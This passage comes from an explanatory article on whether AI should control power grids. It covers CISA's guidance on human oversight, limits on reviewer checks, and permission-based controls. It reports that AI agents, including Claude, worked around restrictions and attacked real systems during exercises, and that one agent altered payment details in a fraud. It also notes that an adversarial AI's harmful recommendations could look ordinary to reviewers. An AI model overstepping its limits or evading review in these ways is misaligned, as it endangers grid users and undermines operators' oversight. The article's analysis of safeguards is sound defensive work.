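Chinese law may slow the move to give AI authority over the grid. Gao Hongchao, a specialist in virtual power plants (groups of small energy sources that one operator manages together), said in Dialogue Earth's *How far can AI improve China's power grid?* that legislation can't yet assign responsibility for an AI tool's mistakes. Gao said grids that put reliability first therefore mostly use AI to assist with decisions. The economist Zhang Shuwei argued that AI doesn't change the value judgement involved in a power shortage. If customers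 want 1,000 kilowatt-hours and the grid has only 800, somebody still has to decide who goes without.

### What the security agencies ask for

The most detailed official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA published in December 2025 with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, including SCADA systems.

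The agencies want utilities to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions. They warn that when AI directly influences control, a problem can grow before operators notice it. A utility can build in points where a person has to step in, for instance when a reading crosses a safety threshold. According to the guidance, language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, because they can produce plausible but false information.

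Every process that uses AI should also be able to run on ordinary automation or manual operation. Utilities should decide beforehand how badly an AI system must perform before they switch it off, and their emergency plans should explain how to bypass it. The agencies worry that staff who rely heavily on AI will lose the skills to work without it. The oblenergos relied on such skills to recover in 2015, and a utility that lost them could not recover the same way.

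The agencies prefer that utilities send data out of the control network to the AI system without giving it a standing connection back in. This works for a system that forecasts or advises, but one that operates breakers needs a path into the control network to send commands. A utility that lets an AI system switch equipment therefore gives up its strongest barrier, and an intruder who took over the system or its supplier could use the same path.

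CISA and its partners also ask utilities to log an AI system's actions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. The 2015 intruders used stolen logins, which made their activity look like that of staff. If the AI system had its own account, staff could see at once which commands came from it and disable the account without locking out dispatchers.

Utilities seem to be far from following this advice. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports an expert's view that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Such a utility might know that a breaker had opened on the AI system's command but not whether the cause was a mistake, bad data or planted instructions.

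The guidance is voluntary. NERC's security standards are binding, but almost all of them date from before generative AI became important. A commentary on Energy Central, an industry website, notes that they contain nothing for or against it. The commentary adds that utilities still aren't free to use AI wherever they like, because the standards apply to the control systems that an AI system would connect to.

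### What a person's approval is worth

Nearly all of these projects depend on a person checking the AI system's work. OATI describes this check as a second line of defence in case a model misses something important. How well it works depends on how careful the person is.

California's figures give a sense of the workload. If staff spread 40 hours evenly over 700 requests, each request would get about three and a half minutes. Suppose the AI system gave a dangerously wrong recommendation once in every 1,000 requests, or 0.7 a day. The rest depends on the share of these errors that reviewers catch:

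| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Errors that get through per day | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 0.007 | About 143 days |
| 90 percent | 0.07 | About 14 days |
| 50 percent | 0.35 | About 3 days |

The error rate is invented, and a mistake about a planned outage would have to get past later checks to affect anyone. But the arithmetic still shows why a reliable system can make its reviewers less useful. A reviewer who has seen hundreds of correct recommendations in a row has little reason to study the next one closely, and utilities buy these systems partly to save the time that careful checking takes.

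The calculation also assumes that errors are random. If an outsider manipulated the system, or the system itself worked against the utility, its harmful recommendations would probably look the most ordinary. Reviewers who catch 90 percent of random errors might catch far fewer of these.

A separate calculation is a better check on an AI system's proposal than rereading the system's own explanation. Khuhro describes a design from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in which AI agents send their proposals to conventional power-flow software, which calculates whether an action would overload a line or push the voltage out of range. This catches physical mistakes whatever their cause, as long as the agent can't alter the software or its data. The laboratory warns that stale data can lead to invalid answers and even cascading failures.

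### AI agents that worked around restrictions

There is some evidence that AI agents don't always respect the limits people set for them. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

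An earlier assessment by Anthropic covers incidents in which its models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. When researchers later edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic notes that the models kept to the exercises they had been given, did not hide what they had done and sometimes tried to stop. It thinks such attacks are unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to carry one out.

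These incidents are weak evidence about grids because they took place on websites and in hacking exercises, and none involved a utility's controls. A language model with a web browser also has many ways to reach a goal, whereas a dispatch agent may have only a short list of permitted commands. The incidents don't show how often a model would exceed its authority in a control room.

The attacks bear on how a utility should limit an AI system's authority. An instruction not to touch certain breakers works only if the system follows it. If the system's account has no permission to operate those breakers, the server will reject the command regardless of why the system sent it, provided the system can't change its own permissions.

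The Energy Central commentary also lists cases of AI agents doing harm, such as one that changed a supplier's payment details and caused a $250,000 fraud. The list is a poor basis for estimating the risk to a control room, because the author got all but one of the examples by asking Google's AI and vouches only for the other, which came from personal knowledge.

### What the 2015 blackout is a precedent for

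The blackout in Ukraine showed that valid commands sent through a utility's own software can cause a large outage while everything works as designed. An AI system with switching authority could therefore cause one without first defeating the grid's safety devices, which is one argument against giving AI systems that authority.

The attack is much weaker evidence about whether an AI system would ever send such commands. People chose to cause the blackout, and their success is no evidence about a machine's goals or error rate. Evidence that an AI system would do this has to come from the behaviour of AI systems themselves, and so far it comes mostly from settings unlike a control room.

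A defender of automation can also point out that human dispatchers make mistakes and that protective relays already operate breakers every day without human approval. But a relay follows a narrow rule that engineers can test in advance, and it normally controls the equipment beside it. An AI agent with a dispatcher's permissions would have far more discretion and control much more equipment. The comparison with relays therefore supports giving AI systems a few well-tested tasks on a limited set of breakers, but offers little support for putting one in charge of a whole control room.
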